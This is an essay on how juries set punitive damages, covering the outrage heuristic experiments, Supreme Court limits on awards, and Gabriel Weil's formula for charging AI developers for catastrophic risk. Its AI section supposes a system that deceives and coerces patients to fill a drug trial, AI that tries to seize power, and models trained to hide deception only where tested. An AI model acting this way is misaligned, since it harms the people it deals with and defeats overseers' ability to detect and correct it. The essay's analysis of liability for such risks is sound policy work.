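# The outrage heuristic in punitive damages and liability for AI harms

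## What punitive damages are for and who sets them

Punitive damages are money that a defendant in a civil lawsuit must pay, on top of compensatory damages, as punishment or deterrence. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) counted forty-seven US states and more than sixty federal statutes that allow them. A jury usually sets the amount, with little guidance.

The outrage heuristic is one account of how jurors set punitive damages. They judge how severely to punish by how outrageous the conduct feels, and experiments suggest that most people do this. A heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one. It saves effort and often gives a decent result, but it goes wrong in predictable ways when the two questions have different answers. The finding bears on AI because the law professor Gabriel Weil, building on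 the deterrence purpose of punitive damages, has proposed using them to make AI developers pay for the risk of catastrophe.

### Torts, judges and juries

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* lists car accidents, punches, keyed cars, defective products and medical malpractice as examples. The ordinary remedy is compensatory damages, money a defendant pays to make good the harm a plaintiff suffered. In theory, the sum is large enough that the plaintiff would not mind whether the accident had happened. Compensatory damages also deter harm, because drivers who must compensate the pedestrians they hit have a reason to slow down.

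Many tort claims rest on negligence, which means the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous.

Judges settle questions of law and juries settle questions of fact. In a negligence case, the judge decides what duty of care the defendant owed, and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it. The judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The jury sets the amount of damages, though a judge can throw out a figure that no reasonable jury could have reached. The judge also decides whether the law allows punitive damages.

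Jurors have wide discretion over the amount of punitive damages. The judge in the smoking trial that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) told jurors that punitive damages serve "to punish misconduct and to deter misconduct" and do not compensate anyone. That instruction gives jurors no way to work out a dollar amount.

### Retribution and deterrence

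That instruction contains both accepted purposes of punitive damages, retribution and deterrence. Retribution means giving wrongdoers what they deserve. Sunstein and colleagues also describe an expressive side to it, in which an award can embody a community's outrage at what the defendant did. Deterrence means discouraging other companies from taking harmful shortcuts by showing them how much it could cost.

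Retribution and deterrence call for different evidence. For retribution, a jury needs to know how bad the conduct was, including what the defendant knew and intended. For deterrence, it needs to know how much harm the conduct causes and how often people who behave this way have to pay damages. The two inquiries may lead to different sums.

*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the standard economic treatment. Its goal is optimal deterrence, which means setting penalties so that a wrongdoer expects to pay exactly the full social cost of the conduct. Suppose a company's conduct causes harm H. If courts always make the company pay H, compensatory damages are enough to achieve this goal. The company will buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and punitive damages would only push it to overspend on precautions.

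Now suppose that some victims never learn who hurt them, or never sue, or sue and lose, so that the company pays with probability p. With compensatory damages alone its expected payment is only p × H, and it will skip precautions that were worth taking. To repair this, the court needs total damages D such that

p × D = H, and therefore D = H/p.

Compensatory damages already cover H of that total. The punitive part is the rest:

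H/p − H = H(1 − p)/p.

If a company causes $1 million of harm and has a one-in-four chance of being held liable, total damages should be $4 million, of which $3 million is punitive. Over four such injuries, the company causes $4 million of harm and, on average, is held liable once and pays $4 million. The table gives other values for the same $1 million harm.

| Chance of liability | Total damages | Punitive part | Punitive to compensatory |
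|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $0 | 0 to 1 |
| 50% | $2 million | $1 million | 1 to 1 |
| 25% | $4 million | $3 million | 3 to 1 |
| 10% | $10 million | $9 million | 9 to 1 |
| 1% | $100 million | $99 million | 99 to 1 |

Harmful conduct stays profitable if damages are too low, but excessive damages lead companies to spend more on safety than the harm justifies, raise prices, or drop useful products.

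The formula includes neither blame nor the defendant's wealth. Dorothy Henderson Shapiro, in an article for the Federalist Society (2009), quotes Polinsky and Shavell as writing that reprehensibility is "in itself irrelevant" to the calculation. Polinsky and Shavell do allow a separate case for punitive damages against malicious acts, where the penalty has to take away a gain to the wrongdoer that society does not want to count. They also doubt that punitive damages work well as retribution against companies, since shareholders and customers often pay while the employees at fault pay nothing extra.

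### The threshold of malice or recklessness

Under current law, Weil told Filan, punitive damages are available only if the plaintiff shows malice or recklessness. Recklessness means roughly that the defendant knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. The wording varies by state. Alabama's statute, for example, covers "oppression, fraud, wantonness, or malice", and Justice Breyer complained in 1996 that the state defined those words broadly enough to cover much milder conduct than they suggest.

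The threshold and the formula can each support punitive damages when the other does not. Suppose a manufacturer takes reasonable care but its product still injures people, and only a quarter of them can trace the injury to its source. Under strict liability, the formula would add punitive damages of three times the compensatory damages, but a court would award none because nobody was reckless. If a man punches a rival in front of witnesses, he is nearly certain to have to pay compensation, so the formula adds almost nothing (leaving aside any satisfaction he got from the punch). A jury could still easily find malice and award punitive damages.

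### The constitutional limits

Even where the threshold is met, the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment limits the amount. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Dr. Ira Gore bought a new BMW in Alabama for $40,750.88 and found out nine months later that the company had repainted it before sale, at a cost of $601.37, and had told nobody. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court cut that to $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court found even the reduced sum "grossly excessive" and gave courts three guideposts for judging such awards:

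- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was;
- how far the punitive damages exceed the harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff;
- how the award compares with civil penalties for similar misconduct.

The jury awarded heavy punitive damages against BMW, but all three guideposts favored the company. The harm was purely economic and the Court saw no bad faith, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was 500 to 1, and the maximum state fine for a comparable violation was $2,000. Polinsky and Shavell set reprehensibility aside, but the Court called it "perhaps the most important" of the three considerations in its constitutional test.

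The jury's $4 million award followed a calculation by Gore's side, which had shown that BMW sold 983 repainted cars as new across the country and proposed $4,000 for each of about 1,000 cars. This is close to what the economists' formula would give if only one buyer in a thousand won a lawsuit. But just 14 of the cars were sold in Alabama, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not punish conduct that was lawful where it happened. Multiplying $4,000 by 14 gives $56,000, a figure the majority mentions in a footnote. Months before Gore's trial, another Alabama jury had heard a similar claim about the same BMW policy. It found fraud and awarded comparable compensatory damages but no punitive damages.

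A ratio of 500 to 1 does not by itself invalidate an award. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on actual damages of $19,000, a ratio of about 526 to 1. TXO had made a claim in bad faith against oil and gas rights that it knew belonged to Alliance. The actual damages were small because the scheme failed. Had it worked, Alliance could have lost millions in royalties, and measured against that potential harm the ratio was no more than 10 to 1. A court may therefore count harm that the defendant risked but did not cause. Potential harm could not justify the award against BMW in the same way, because repainting a car risked nothing worse.

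The Court tightened its guidance on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003; text on FindLaw). State Farm, an insurer, refused to settle claims against its customer Curtis Campbell for the $50,000 policy limit, lost at trial, and at first declined to cover the excess. Its lawyer suggested that the Campbells put for-sale signs on their property. A jury later awarded them $2.6 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut these to $1 million and $25 million, but Utah's highest court restored the $145 million. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award. Justice Kennedy wrote that, in practice, few awards that exceed a single-digit ratio "to a significant degree" will satisfy due process, and that the limit may be one to one where compensatory damages are substantial. A one-to-one ratio would have given the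 Campbells about $1 million in punitive damages.

Utah's court had relied partly on a deterrence argument. According to testimony, State Farm hid its methods so well that it would face punishment in at most one case out of 50,000. At a probability of one in 50,000, the formula gives total damages of $50 billion for a $1 million harm. That figure assumes every hidden case caused as much harm as the Campbells', which is doubtful, and nobody asked for such a sum. Kennedy did not dispute the probability, but replied that the argument "had little to do with the actual harm sustained by the Campbells". In a Federalist Society article, Shapiro objects that this misses the point of deterrence theory. He is right on the economics, because the multiplier exists entirely to account for the cases that escape punishment.

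Both *Gore* and *State Farm* allow a higher ratio when an injury is hard to detect, but how much higher is unclear. A firm limit of nine to one would let courts apply the formula in full only where the chance of liability is at least 10 per cent, and a limit of one to one only where it is at least 50 per cent. A lower chance of liability requires a larger multiplier, which a court is more likely to strike down.

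In *Williams*, the U.S. Supreme Court added a limit by holding, five to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Jesse Williams had died of smoking-related cancer, and a jury awarded his estate $821,000 in compensatory and $79.5 million in punitive damages against Philip Morris for deceit. The estate's lawyer had asked jurors to think about how many other people like Williams there had been in Oregon over forty years. The Court reasoned that Philip Morris had no chance to show that some of those smokers knew the danger, and that jurors could only guess how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt.

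Jurors may still consider the risk to the public when they decide how reprehensible the conduct was. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (edited version by Gillman, Graber and Whittington), argued that a jury that raises its award because strangers were hurt is punishing the defendant for hurting them, just as a court should punish a murderer more severely if his bomb also injures bystanders. It is hard to see how a juror choosing a single number could separate judging reprehensibility from punishing harm to strangers.

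The ruling is hard to reconcile with the deterrence formula, because the amount above H represents harm to people who never recovered anything, most of whom are not parties to the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court also narrowed *TXO* by explaining that "potential harm" in its ratio test means harm the defendant might have done to the plaintiff. The risk of a disaster for millions of other people can make the conduct more reprehensible, but it does not increase the harm figure used in the ratio. Both points pose difficulties for Weil's proposal to make developers pay for catastrophes that did not happen.

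The Court went further in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), when it set one to one as the upper limit in a maritime case and criticized the "stark unpredictability" of punitive awards. The decision rests on federal maritime law, so it does not bind state courts in ordinary tort cases, though Shapiro saw hints that the Court might extend it. Del Rossi and Viscusi, who study "blockbuster" punitive awards of $100 million or more, found that *State Farm* reduced the number and total value of these awards each year, and that a general one-to-one rule would eliminate most of them.

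*TXO*, *Gore*, *State Farm* and *Williams* were all still good law in late 2024, though *TXO* applied as interpreted in *Williams*. A 2024 Westlaw copy of the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003) carries a yellow flag because a federal trial court in Pennsylvania declined to follow part of it, which it considered dicta (remarks not needed to decide the case). Westlaw marks overruled decisions with a red flag.

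Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, concludes that the US Supreme Court has "all but rejected" economic deterrence in favour of retribution. But punitive damages belong to state law, and Sharkey points out that state legislatures and courts keep some freedom to make deterrence their goal. They would have to stay within federal limits, and the Court has not said how a state could tell a jury to multiply damages to account for victims who have not sued, yet not punish the defendant on their behalf.

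## How jurors turn outrage into a dollar award

Jurors who award punitive damages have to choose a dollar amount, whether the state wants the damages to punish or to deter. Sunstein and colleagues call their account of how jurors do this the outrage model.

When a juror hears what the defendant did, they feel some degree of outrage, which depends mostly on shared norms about how people should behave. Outrage produces punitive intent, meaning how severely the juror wants to punish the defendant, but harm also affects it. A juror may find two companies equally outrageous and still want to punish one of them more because its customer suffered a worse injury, much as criminal law punishes murder more than attempted murder. The juror then has to express punitive intent in dollars. The defendant's size affects the amount, because an award that would hurt a small firm may mean little to a giant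 one.

Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, reduced the model to a formula:

punitive damages = outrageousness of the conduct × severity of the harm × translation factor.

The translation factor is the rate at which a juror converts punitive intent into money. Unlike the economists' deterrence formula, it leaves out the chance that the defendant will be held liable.

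### The 1998 experiment

To test the model, the researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. Everyone read ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company, and assumed that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensatory damages. The ten cases came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and, for four of the cases, in how badly the customer was hurt. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, and a second rated how severely to punish it, both from 0 to 6. A third group wrote down an amount of punitive damages.

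People from different backgrounds ranked the cases in nearly the same order. When the researchers compared average punishment ratings across groups defined by sex, ethnicity, income, education or age, the median correlation was .99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Women were slightly harsher than men, by an average of 0.37 points on the punishment scale. Individuals within each group still disagreed.

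The researchers then tested whether one jury's verdict would predict another's. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 responses at random and treated the median as the verdict of a simulated jury. They then drew new juries for the same cases and compared the two sets of verdicts. Over many repetitions, the typical correlation was .87 for outrage and .89 for punishment, but only .42 for dollars. With simulated juries of 30 people, the correlation for dollars rose to .80, but that is far more jurors than a court would seat.

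The different versions of the cases also showed where harm and company size enter the process:

| Change to the case | Outrage rating | Punishment rating | Average punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse injury | No change | Small rise | From $727,599 to $1,171,251 |
| Larger company | No significant change | No significant change | From $526,398 to $1,009,994 |

The model predicts this pattern. Company size has a fairly modest effect, since the larger companies had roughly ten times the annual profits but paid less than twice as much.

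### Scaling without a modulus

To explain why people who agree about punishment disagree so much about money, the researchers draw on laboratory studies in which people rate the brightness of lights or the loudness of sounds. If the scale has no upper limit, experimenters usually supply a modulus, a reference item with a number already attached ("call this tone 10"). Without one, each person picks their own reference point. This scaling without a modulus produces ratings that vary enormously between people, even when they agree about which sounds are louder and by how much.

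Suppose two jurors agree that one company deserves five times as much punishment as another. The first juror awards $100,000 against the milder offender and $500,000 against the worse one. The second awards $2 million and $10 million. Both keep the five-to-one ratio, but each company would pay 20 times as much if the second juror decided the case. On a scale from 0 to 6, labeled at each end, the two jurors could easily have matched each other's ratings.

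Dollar awards cannot go below zero but have no upper limit, so a few are enormous. Awards also vary more when the average award is higher, so they are least predictable in the cases people consider worst.

If this explanation is right, clearer legal standards would help little. Justice Breyer complained in *Gore* that Alabama's standards were too vague to restrain a jury. Sunstein and colleagues also worry about arbitrary awards, but they blame the dollar scale. They expect awards to be erratic even with detailed instructions, as long as jurors answer in dollars. They cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others on awards for pain and suffering. Telling people the average award for a similar injury, the usual range, or the awards in a few similar cases gave them a modulus, and their figures varied much less.

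### Converting ratings into dollars

The researchers propose that jurors rate how severely to punish the defendant and that a formula convert the rating into dollars. They treated the median award among everyone who set one for a case as the community's view of that case. They then fitted separate curves for medium-sized and large companies, linking punishment ratings to these medians.

For each of 28 cases, 100 simulated juries set dollar amounts and another 100 rated punishment, and those ratings were then converted to dollars. The converted ratings came closer to the community's figure in 25 cases. In the median case, the juries' dollar amounts had 2.18 times as much error as the converted ratings. In one case with a community figure of $1 million, the typical error was $913,481 for the juries' dollar amounts and $402,414 for the converted ratings.

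The improvement would probably be somewhat smaller in practice, because the researchers tested the curves on the same cases they had used to fit them. A bigger limitation is that "error" here means distance from what the public would award, so if that amount is a poor deterrent, the conversion reproduces it more reliably. Sunstein and colleagues also suggest having experts set the conversion, based on how a given award would affect a company, while the jury still decides how severe the punishment should be.

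### Judging one case at a time

Judgments on a rating scale can still be inconsistent. In the 1998 experiment, each person judged one case alone before seeing the other nine. People who saw a case alone tended to rate it closer to the middle of the scale. Comparing it with other cases made serious cases look more serious and mild ones milder.

The 2001 paper reports a larger effect when the cases involved different kinds of harm. In its experiment, 1,035 people, also from Travis County, each judged one case alone and then a second case in comparison with it. Each pair had one case of physical injury and one of financial loss. In one pair, a child was hospitalized after one company's childproof safety cap failed, while another company sold repainted cars as new. The median award for the injury cases was $1 million when people judged them alone and $2.25 million when they compared them with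 a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly.

The researchers explain this by how people use categories. Most people will call an eagle large and a cabin small, even though they know the cabin is bigger, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. In the same way, people judging a fraud alone compare it with other frauds and may find it outrageous, without considering how it compares with injuring a child. Surprisingly, this also affects dollar amounts, which are supposed to mean the same thing in every case.

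Real jurors judge one case at a time, and lawyers aren't allowed to tell them about awards in other cases. Sunstein and colleagues oppose showing jurors some comparison cases, because whoever chose the cases could push the award up or down. They would rather have judges compare awards across different kinds of harm, though they admit that judges are also prone to the mistake of considering a case in isolation unless the law requires them to make the comparison.

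### What deliberation does

Unlike real jurors, the members of the simulated juries did not talk to each other. To test whether discussion moderates extreme views, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury watched a video of an actor reading one of 15 injury cases. For most of the cases, the video included short closing arguments for both sides. The jurors privately wrote down a punishment rating or a dollar amount, then had 30 minutes to agree on a verdict. Afterwards they repeated the process using the other scale.

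Discussion made jurors' punishment ratings more extreme. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, reports that on a scale from 0 to 8, juries ended up harsher than their median member if that member's initial rating was 4 or above, and more lenient if it was lower. Jurors who thought a shopper's fall on an escalator was a genuine accident became more forgiving, while those who were angry about a defective yacht that nearly drowned a man became angrier.

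Discussion usually raised a jury's dollar award above the median its members had favored beforehand, an effect called the severity shift. In the yacht case, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. Across all the cases, 27 per cent of dollar verdicts matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had favored before discussion. One jury whose members had initially favored between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $50 million.

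*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) attributes the shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

Deliberation did not make dollar awards predictable either. When the researchers compared different juries on the same set of cases, the correlation was .69 for punishment ratings and .24 for dollars. These were mostly six-person juries, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for the simulated juries of 12. The correlation between independent juries judging the same cases estimates the share of variation that comes from differences between the cases. For dollar awards that share should be about 24 per cent, which leaves most of the variation unexplained by the facts of the case. The draft mistakenly squares the .24, so it attributes only 6 per cent of the variation to the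 cases and overstates the noise.

Juries that gave exactly the same punishment rating awarded very different sums:

| Punishment rating (0 to 8) | Juries | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | $0 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| 4 | 90 | $200,000 | $825,000 | $5 million |
| 6 | 74 | $500,000 | $2.75 million | $25 million |
| 8 | 12 | $1 million | $15 million | $100 million |

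At a rating of 4, which the scale labels "substantial" punishment, a defendant near the top of the range of awards would pay 25 times as much as one near the bottom. Schkade and colleagues think this happened because discussion pushed awards higher and higher awards vary more, not because the discussions were irrational. The spread of awards grew with their average in the same way for juries as for individuals.

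### Mock juries and real awards

The people in the 1998 experiment read brief summaries, heard no lawyers and never met the other members of their "jury". Sunstein and colleagues acknowledged these limits and said the arguments at a real trial could make awards more or less varied. They also pointed out that real jurors hear how much the plaintiff is asking for. Jurors who are unsure of their own figure tend to start from whatever number is available, which is called anchoring. If everyone knew the anchor in advance, awards would become more predictable, but a plaintiff's demand is a poor measure of what the defendant should pay.

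The Phoenix study answered some of these objections by adding deliberation and a brief argument from each side, but it was still nothing like a full trial. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, argues that this difference matters a great deal. The article reviews *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide*, a 2002 book that collected these experiments with related ones and urged serious consideration of replacing jury awards with a system of civil fines. Vidmar objects that the cases were very brief, that the information in them heavily favored the plaintiff, and that the defense never proposed a lower figure. The last point seems especially important because, if jurors are influenced by any number they hear, a figure from the defense might well lower awards, and the experiments cannot show by how much.

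Vidmar also faults the book for neglecting data on real verdicts. He and Mary Rose found that Florida's state courts produced only about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998. Cases against drunk or otherwise impaired drivers accounted for about 23 per cent of these awards, and product liability cases for about 7 per cent, or fewer than two a year. Most of the mock juries judged a kind of case that rarely leads to punitive damages. Vidmar adds that real awards are generally modest compared with compensatory damages. Sharkey has criticized the book for neglecting how appeals courts control extreme awards.

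This is good evidence against the idea that juries everywhere are awarding huge punitive damages. It is weaker evidence about whether two juries would agree on the same case, because real cases rarely go before two juries. The two Alabama trials over BMW's repainting policy were nearly the same case, and only one of those juries awarded punitive damages.

Theodore Eisenberg and his co-authors raised a different objection in 1997, when they found that the logarithm of punitive damages in real verdicts is fairly predictable from the facts of a case, especially the size of the compensatory award. On a logarithmic scale, going from $100,000 to $1 million is the same distance as going from $1 million to $10 million. Sunstein and colleagues accept the finding but reply that the parties pay in dollars, not log dollars. Suppose a model predicts an award of $1 million and is usually right to within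 a factor of three. That is impressive if awards range from a few thousand dollars to hundreds of millions, but the defendant still doesn't know whether to expect $333,000 or $3 million.

The two sides also measure different things, so both findings can be true. Eisenberg measures how well the features of a case predict the punitive award, while the experiments measure how well one jury's award predicts another's when those features stay fixed. The compensatory award is the best predictor of the punitive one, but a company deciding how careful to be doesn't yet know what the compensatory award would be.

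*Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that juries usually use reasonable strategies to evaluate conflicting evidence, though these strategies occasionally mislead them. This fits the experiments, in which mock jurors were quite good at judging which conduct was worse but had trouble setting a dollar amount.

### Exxon's funding

Exxon paid for both the 1998 study and the Phoenix study while it was fighting a multibillion-dollar punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The researchers disclosed this and said Exxon was not responsible for their analysis or conclusions. Hastie and Viscusi, who co-wrote the book, also credit the National Science Foundation and a Harvard research center with supporting some related work. Vidmar notes that Exxon later cited the research in its own litigation.

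When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* in 2008, Justice Souter listed several of these studies in a footnote and wrote of the research that "we decline to rely on it" because Exxon had partly funded it. The Court still found punitive awards too unpredictable and reduced the award from $2.5 billion to $507 million. *The Lessons of the Supreme Court’s Recent Decision Granting a Huge Victory* (Sebok, 2008) calls the result a huge victory for Exxon. According to ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected*, critics said that Souter had disclaimed the studies and then adopted their approach.

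The Court relied instead on statistics from real verdicts, and some of the scholars who had compiled them objected. In a later article, whose abstract the law firm Horvitz & Levy reproduces, they argue that sound research finds no mass of runaway awards. They call it paradoxical that the Court accepted this and still worried about predictability.

Exxon's funding is a good reason to look closely at the research, but it does not show that the results are wrong. The researchers described their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, and *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) presented the technical analysis in an academic journal. The explanation based on scaling without a modulus also draws on older work about lights and sounds, unrelated to lawsuits. Vidmar raises, but does not pursue, a subtler worry that Exxon may have influenced which studies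 got funded, which could bias a whole body of research even if every study was conducted honestly. That possibility gives more reason to doubt the book's case for taking punitive damages away from juries than to doubt the basic finding that jurors agree more about punishment than about dollars.

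## Gabriel Weil's formula for catastrophic AI risk

Gabriel Weil wants juries to award punitive damages for AI catastrophes that have not happened. His proposal responds to a gap in ordinary liability, which gives a company a reason to prevent harm only if somebody can make the company pay for it.

Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts. Even if the courts survived, a company that killed a million people would owe far more than it owned or could insure, so it would go bankrupt and most of the victims' families would get nothing. Weil calls risks of such harm "uninsurable", meaning that nobody could collect a court judgment for it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he argues that most of the expected harm from AI is probably of this kind. A developer could therefore compensate every victim who is able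 to collect and still have good financial reasons to take too much risk.

Weil gave Filan the example of a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected profit is $50 billion. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion. If profit is the only benefit, this is a bad bet for the world, but it is still an excellent bet for the company because the company cannot lose more than everything it has.

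### Charging for catastrophe in smaller cases

Weil proposes charging developers for uninsurable risk when their systems cause smaller harms with the same underlying causes. His main example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue.

Compensatory damages would cover the patients' injuries. But a system willing to deceive and coerce people to reach its goal might have done something far worse. Its goal may have been limited to this one trial, or it may not have understood its situation well enough to try anything bigger, but the developer could not have been sure of that beforehand. Weil would therefore also award the patients punitive damages, in proportion to the catastrophe the developer risked.

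The idea extends the Polinsky-Shavell multiplier from injured people who never sue to people who will probably never be injured at all.

### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives this formula for the punitive damages due to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, which means the probability of each possible catastrophe times its cost, added together.
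- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. This is the percentage fall in uninsurable risk for each one per cent fall in that injury, when the developer takes precautions against it.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

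CP/CT gives each plaintiff a share of N equal to their share of the compensable harm. EP/EA then moves money toward the injuries most closely tied to catastrophe. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the harm to patients also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent.

Suppose the system that ran the drug trial had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, so that N is $80 billion. The expected compensable harm is $100 million, one patient's compensatory damages are $1 million, and the relative elasticity, EP/EA, is 1. Then:

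S = $80 billion × ($1 million / $100 million) × 1 = $800 million.

The patient would receive 800 times their compensatory damages, a huge windfall. Weil's full paper on the proposal, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), discusses legislation to divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The developer's incentive is the same whoever receives the money.

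The result depends heavily on the estimate of extinction risk:

| Estimated risk of extinction | N | Punitive damages for a $1 million injury | Punitive to compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $8 million | 8 to 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $800 million | 800 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $80 billion | 80,000 to 1 |

With the highest estimate, a hundred such patients would win a total of $8 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil accepts that damages would be too large to collect if a system had a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, but this also happens at much lower risks. The threat of bankruptcy is a strong deterrent, but it's the same whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in 100, so it gives a developer little reason to move from the higher risk to the lower one.

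### Estimating uninsurable risk

A jury would have to estimate N as it stood when the developer trained or deployed the system, using what the developer knew or should have known. Weil suggests breaking the problem into pathways to catastrophe. For each pathway, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable system would do so. If both chances are one in a thousand, the risk from that pathway is one in a million. Adding up the expected harm from the tested pathways gives a minimum for N, because there may be untested ones.

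Testers can use the accident that led to the lawsuit to decide which pathways to examine, but Weil says they should not raise their probability estimates because of it, since the developer didn't know it would happen. In his interview with Filan, he acknowledged that the way a system failed can be evidence about what its developer should have known.

N also depends on how large a harm must be before it is uninsurable. Weil told Filan that the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion, although his paper assumes a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let developers prove they can get more coverage. A developer with a $100 billion policy would face compensatory damages for disasters up to that size, and only larger disasters would count toward N.

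Under most states' laws, wrongful death damages cover the survivors' losses but not the value of the victim's life to the victim. Taken literally, these laws would set the damages for quick and painless human extinction at zero, because there would be no survivors. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but he recommends changing the statutes so that damages include the victim's own loss.

### Expected harm or actual harm

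Weil defines CT in two ways that can give very different numbers. He first calls it the total *expected* compensable harm, then says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system "has actually done".

Suppose the system had a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million in compensable harm and a 90 per cent chance of causing none. The expected harm is $10 million. If the accident happens, the actual harm is $100 million. With N at $80 billion and relative elasticity at 1, the two definitions give:

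| | CT is expected harm | CT is actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $10 million | $100 million |
| Punitive damages for a $1 million injury | $8 billion | $800 million |
| Punitive damages for all plaintiffs | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| Developer's expected payment beforehand | $80 billion | $8 billion |

Only the expected-harm definition makes the developer's expected payment equal N. If CT is the actual harm, the developer expects to pay a tenth of N, because nine times out of ten there is no lawsuit.

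Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay roughly the amount of harm they expect to cause, which requires CT to be the expected harm. The passage he quotes from the full paper supports this definition, because it measures N at the time of training or deployment. But he also writes in his post that the developer in the drug example would pay a millionth of the cost of extinction across all the related cases, which is the total under the actual-harm definition. The expected-harm definition is better for deterrence, though it requires a jury to estimate how likely the accident was and then award ten times as much.

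### Near misses

The formula only works if a dangerous system is likely to cause a smaller, related harm before it causes a catastrophe. Weil says the smaller harm doesn't have to happen, because developers will take precautions as long as they expect to pay if it does. If they think a system will either behave well or cause a catastrophe without warning, they have no reason to expect punitive damages.

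Filan worried about systems capable enough to do serious damage and get away with it. Weil replied that such a system might still try to seize power and fail, harming some people, or might care so little about the long term that it didn't mind getting caught. But he admitted that some kinds of catastrophe may not come with near misses, and said other policies would have to deal with those. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also doubts that harms correlated with uninsurable risk will be easy to find.

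Weil himself also warns that developers may remove the harms that lead to lawsuits without making catastrophe any less likely. A developer could train its system never to lie to patients, yet leave it just as willing to deceive people in situations nobody tested.

The formula offers some protection if CT is the expected harm. Suppose the developer cuts the chance of the drug-trial accident from 10 to 5 per cent and leaves N unchanged. CT falls from $10 million to $5 million, so the punitive damages for all plaintiffs double to $1.6 trillion. The developer is half as likely to pay them, so its expected payment is still $80 billion. If CT is the actual harm, the same change cuts the expected payment from $8 billion to $4 billion, so the developer profits from hiding the problem.

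This protection has limits because a developer that eliminates all compensable harm pays nothing, as Weil acknowledges. The damages become too large to collect long before that point.

Weil's other answer is to put heavy weight on elasticity. If the cheapest way to stop a particular harm is a superficial fix, that harm has low elasticity and should attract little in punitive damages. But dividing by EA means elasticity only affects how the plaintiffs share N. If every harm has an elasticity of 0.01, then EA is also 0.01, the relative elasticity is 1, and the developer owes the full amount for accidents that have almost nothing to do with catastrophe. Courts would need a separate rule to decide which harms are related closely enough to catastrophe to count.

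### The insurance requirement

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems. The required coverage would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities, which regulators would predict before training and measure before deployment. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy would have to wait.

This helps with developers who don't believe in catastrophic risk or don't expect near misses. Punitive damages won't worry an executive who thinks the chance of having to pay them is negligible, but an insurer makes its own estimate and loses money if that estimate is too low. However, the insurer has to consider uninsurable risk only if the policy covers the punitive damages that Weil wants to attach to that risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*,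 argue that insurance without liability is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they create.

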